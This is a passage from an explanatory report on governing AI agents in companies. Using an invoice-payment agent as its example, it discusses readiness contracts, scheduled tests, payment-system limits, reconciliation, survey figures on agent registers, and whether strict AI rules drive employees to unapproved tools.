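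The threshold would miss small errors that happen often. Each forgotten deposit costs $1,000 on an invoice of about $5,000, which is well below the threshold and wouldn't trigger a request. Lowering the threshold to $5,000 would cover many of these invoices but would also bring back the flood of requests.

### Levy and Berger's readiness contract

Because agents can drift, testing one before launch isn't enough. Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that an agent must meet before people rely on it. The process has five steps:

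1. The builder registers the agent, names an owner, and describes its task, its importance, what it depends on and what a good result looks like.
2. Software maps everything the agent needs, such as its model, files, permissions and schedule, and whoever uses its results.
3. The software turns the map and the builder's examples into conditions it can test.
4. It tests these conditions at regular intervals and after relevant changes.
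5. It classifies any failure, estimates how serious it is and tells the owner what to fix. For important agents it also alerts an administrator, and the company may restrict the agent until it passes again.

Their example is an agent that extracts information from technical documents. Adapted to the clerk's agent, the five conditions might be that the mailbox and order records are reachable, that a search for a known order returns the current version, that the payment system returns the expected fields, that each payment entry has a supplier, amount and date, and that the agent has a valid owner. If any condition fails, somebody should look before relying on the agent, although the next payment may still be correct.

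The builder only has to contribute knowledge of the work and doesn't have to learn how to monitor software. But the contract will be missing anything the builder forgets, such as the deposits the clerk forgot.

Tests can also raise false alarms. Suppose the software reruns twenty old invoices every working day and the agent handles each correctly 99% of the time. Even if nothing has changed, at least one will fail on 18% of days (1 − 0.99²⁰), or almost four times a month. If the software raised an alarm only when the same invoice failed twice in a row, false alarms would fall to about 0.2% of days, assuming the failures were independent. Levy and Berger accept that frequent checks add cost and noise, and recommend stricter contracts only for important work.

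A prototype auditor, built as a custom GPT, examines a description of an agent and any evidence supplied with it. Its developers tested it on six scenarios, writing down the expected finding for each beforehand. Four had a clear fault: a missing source document, a missing output field, a tool error and an agent without a valid owner. The other two had too little evidence to judge, and the auditor was supposed to report that. It gave the expected finding in all six.

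This shows the idea is feasible, but not that it reduces failures. Levy and Berger wrote the scenarios themselves and supplied the evidence, so the auditor had to interpret symptoms but didn't have to find them in a working agent. There were also only six cases, and an auditor that was right just 61% of the time would get all six right about once in twenty attempts. The prototype doesn't run on a schedule unless someone connects it to one, and because it relies on a language model, it can drift like the agents it checks.

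### Three faults in the invoice agent

The clerk's agent might fail to account for deposits, lose its connection to the order records or pay the same invoice twice. Different controls would stop each of these failures. In the table, central limits include limits in the payment system and on the agent platform.

| Control | Forgotten deposit | Expired connection | Duplicate payment |
|---|---|---|---|
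| Register with named owners | No | Shows whom to alert | No |
| Review before use | If the reviewer knows about deposits | No | If the reviewer asks about duplicates |
| Central limits | If the system counts deposits towards each order | No | Usually |
| Narrow access rights | No | No | No |
| Approval of large payments | Rarely | No | Only for large invoices |
| Scheduled tests | If a test includes a deposit | At the next test | If a test includes a duplicate |
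| Reconciliation with suppliers' statements | Yes | Late, when unpaid invoices appear | Yes |
| Yearly retirement date | If the owner rethinks the rules | No | If the owner rethinks the rules |

An expired connection does little harm if the agent then passes every invoice to the clerk, who will notice at once. It is more dangerous if the agent keeps using an old copy of the order records. At 400 invoices a month, or about 20 per working day, a daily test would limit the problem to roughly 20 invoices, while a monthly test could let through all 400. Somebody also has to receive the test results, which is why the test needs the owner named in the register.

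The payment system is the best place to stop duplicate payments, because a limit there doesn't depend on the agent or its instructions. It can refuse a second payment with the same supplier and invoice number. That check fails if the supplier resends invoice 1047 as 1047-R, so the system could also refuse any payment that would bring the total paid above the purchase order amount.

The second limit might also stop the deposit error, but only if someone recorded the deposit against that order. If the company has recorded a $1,000 deposit against a $5,000 order, a further payment of $5,000 would exceed the total and the system would reject it. The limit would also stop some correct payments, such as those to a supplier who bills freight on top of the order, and the clerk would have to handle those by hand.

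Reconciling payments with suppliers' statements catches the deposit error even when the company's own records are incomplete. The agent schedules payments for their due dates, so comparing the schedule with the statements a few days earlier would stop the overpayment instead of just revealing it. Someone in accounts would have to do this regularly, and suppliers who send no statements would remain unchecked. A finance manager who can't cover every supplier could start with those who receive the most money and those who usually ask for deposits.

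### What companies had in place by late 2026

Many companies had some of these controls, but few had a complete set. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 21% of organisations had a real-time register of agents and 32% had records that were updated more slowly. Another 32% planned to build a register within a year, and 8% had none.

Gartner (2026) reported in April that only 13% of organisations thought they had the right governance for agents. The figure apparently comes from a survey of 360 IT leaders that Gartner (2025) carried out in May and June 2025, a year before Agent 365 went on general sale.

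More recent surveys still show widespread dissatisfaction. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. The 87% in the title are those who saw a gap in approval and control. *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) describes research by the software company Veeam in which 70% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said that automated AI workflows used sensitive data without full oversight. Veeam sells data protection, and few organisations would meet a standard of "full oversight" for any software.

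Microsoft's own system was also incomplete. In its April slides, the company described monitoring as having "partial blind spots". In August, it was still developing the automation and the risk signals in Agent 365. A manager on the project said the hardest part, more than the technology, had been getting the IT, security and business teams to meet every week and make decisions from the same facts.

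To learn whether registers or reviews reduce incidents, researchers would have to compare organisations that have them with similar ones that don't. Neither of two Cloud Security Alliance surveys includes such a comparison. In the January survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 47% in the other. The gap could reflect different samples or different ideas of what counts as an incident.

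### Do strict rules drive builders to other tools?

The main dispute is over how strict the controls should be. Gartner argues that blocking agents is not a long-term solution because employees will turn to shadow AI (tools their employer hasn't approved), which it considers far riskier. Others worry that loose rules leave a company with many agents that nobody watches. Some evidence supports each view, but most of it concerns chatbots.

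Employees do break AI rules. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) describes a survey in which 91% of executives said their organisation had such policies. The survey came from Zapier, which sells tools for building agents and benefits if companies conclude that restrictions fail.

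Some of these employees may not know the rules. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, 41 of 65 people were unaware of any AI policy and 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details. Clearer rules might therefore prevent some violations without being stricter.

Testing whether strictness itself causes evasion requires comparing strict employers with lenient ones. *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, by the training company Section, reports that 43% of knowledge workers used AI regularly where employers banned it, compared with 64% where employers had no stated position. Bans were therefore associated with about a third less use, but all the remaining use broke the rules, so employees had a reason to hide it. The comparison can't show that bans caused the difference, because employers with different AI policies, such as a bank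 and a marketing agency, also differ in other ways.

Some people hide their AI use by moving it to personal laptops or accounts. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) interviewed blind and low-vision software professionals, three of whom described using AI on personal laptops to avoid detection. They had an unusually strong reason, since some feared being slower than their colleagues without it. Deel, which sells workforce software, quotes a security consultant whose client banned ChatGPT and monitored its engineers. About six weeks later, the consultant's team found three of them copying text from ChatGPT through a personal account.

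Offering an approved tool may help, but only if it meets employees' needs. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that approved tools often don't, and cites a survey of more than 1,000 American employees in which 59% used unapproved tools. Among executives and senior managers, 93% did, so the people responsible for enforcing the rules may be among those most likely to break them.

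The evidence that loose rules do harm is no stronger. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites an IBM study in which organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per data breach. This supports keeping track of AI, but it could equally support Gartner's argument that companies should give employees an approved alternative. The finding that 82% had discovered unknown agents shows that unwatched agents are common, but not whether lenient or strict rules led to them.

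Agents may also be easier to restrict than chatbots. An employee can paste an invoice into a personal chatbot even if company policy forbids it, but an unapproved agent can't schedule a payment unless someone gives it access to the payment system. The company can therefore let the clerk experiment freely with copies of old invoices and strictly control access to the payment system. The clerk could still get around that restriction by letting an outside agent use the clerk's own login, so the limits on duplicate payments and order totals have to apply to people's accounts as well.
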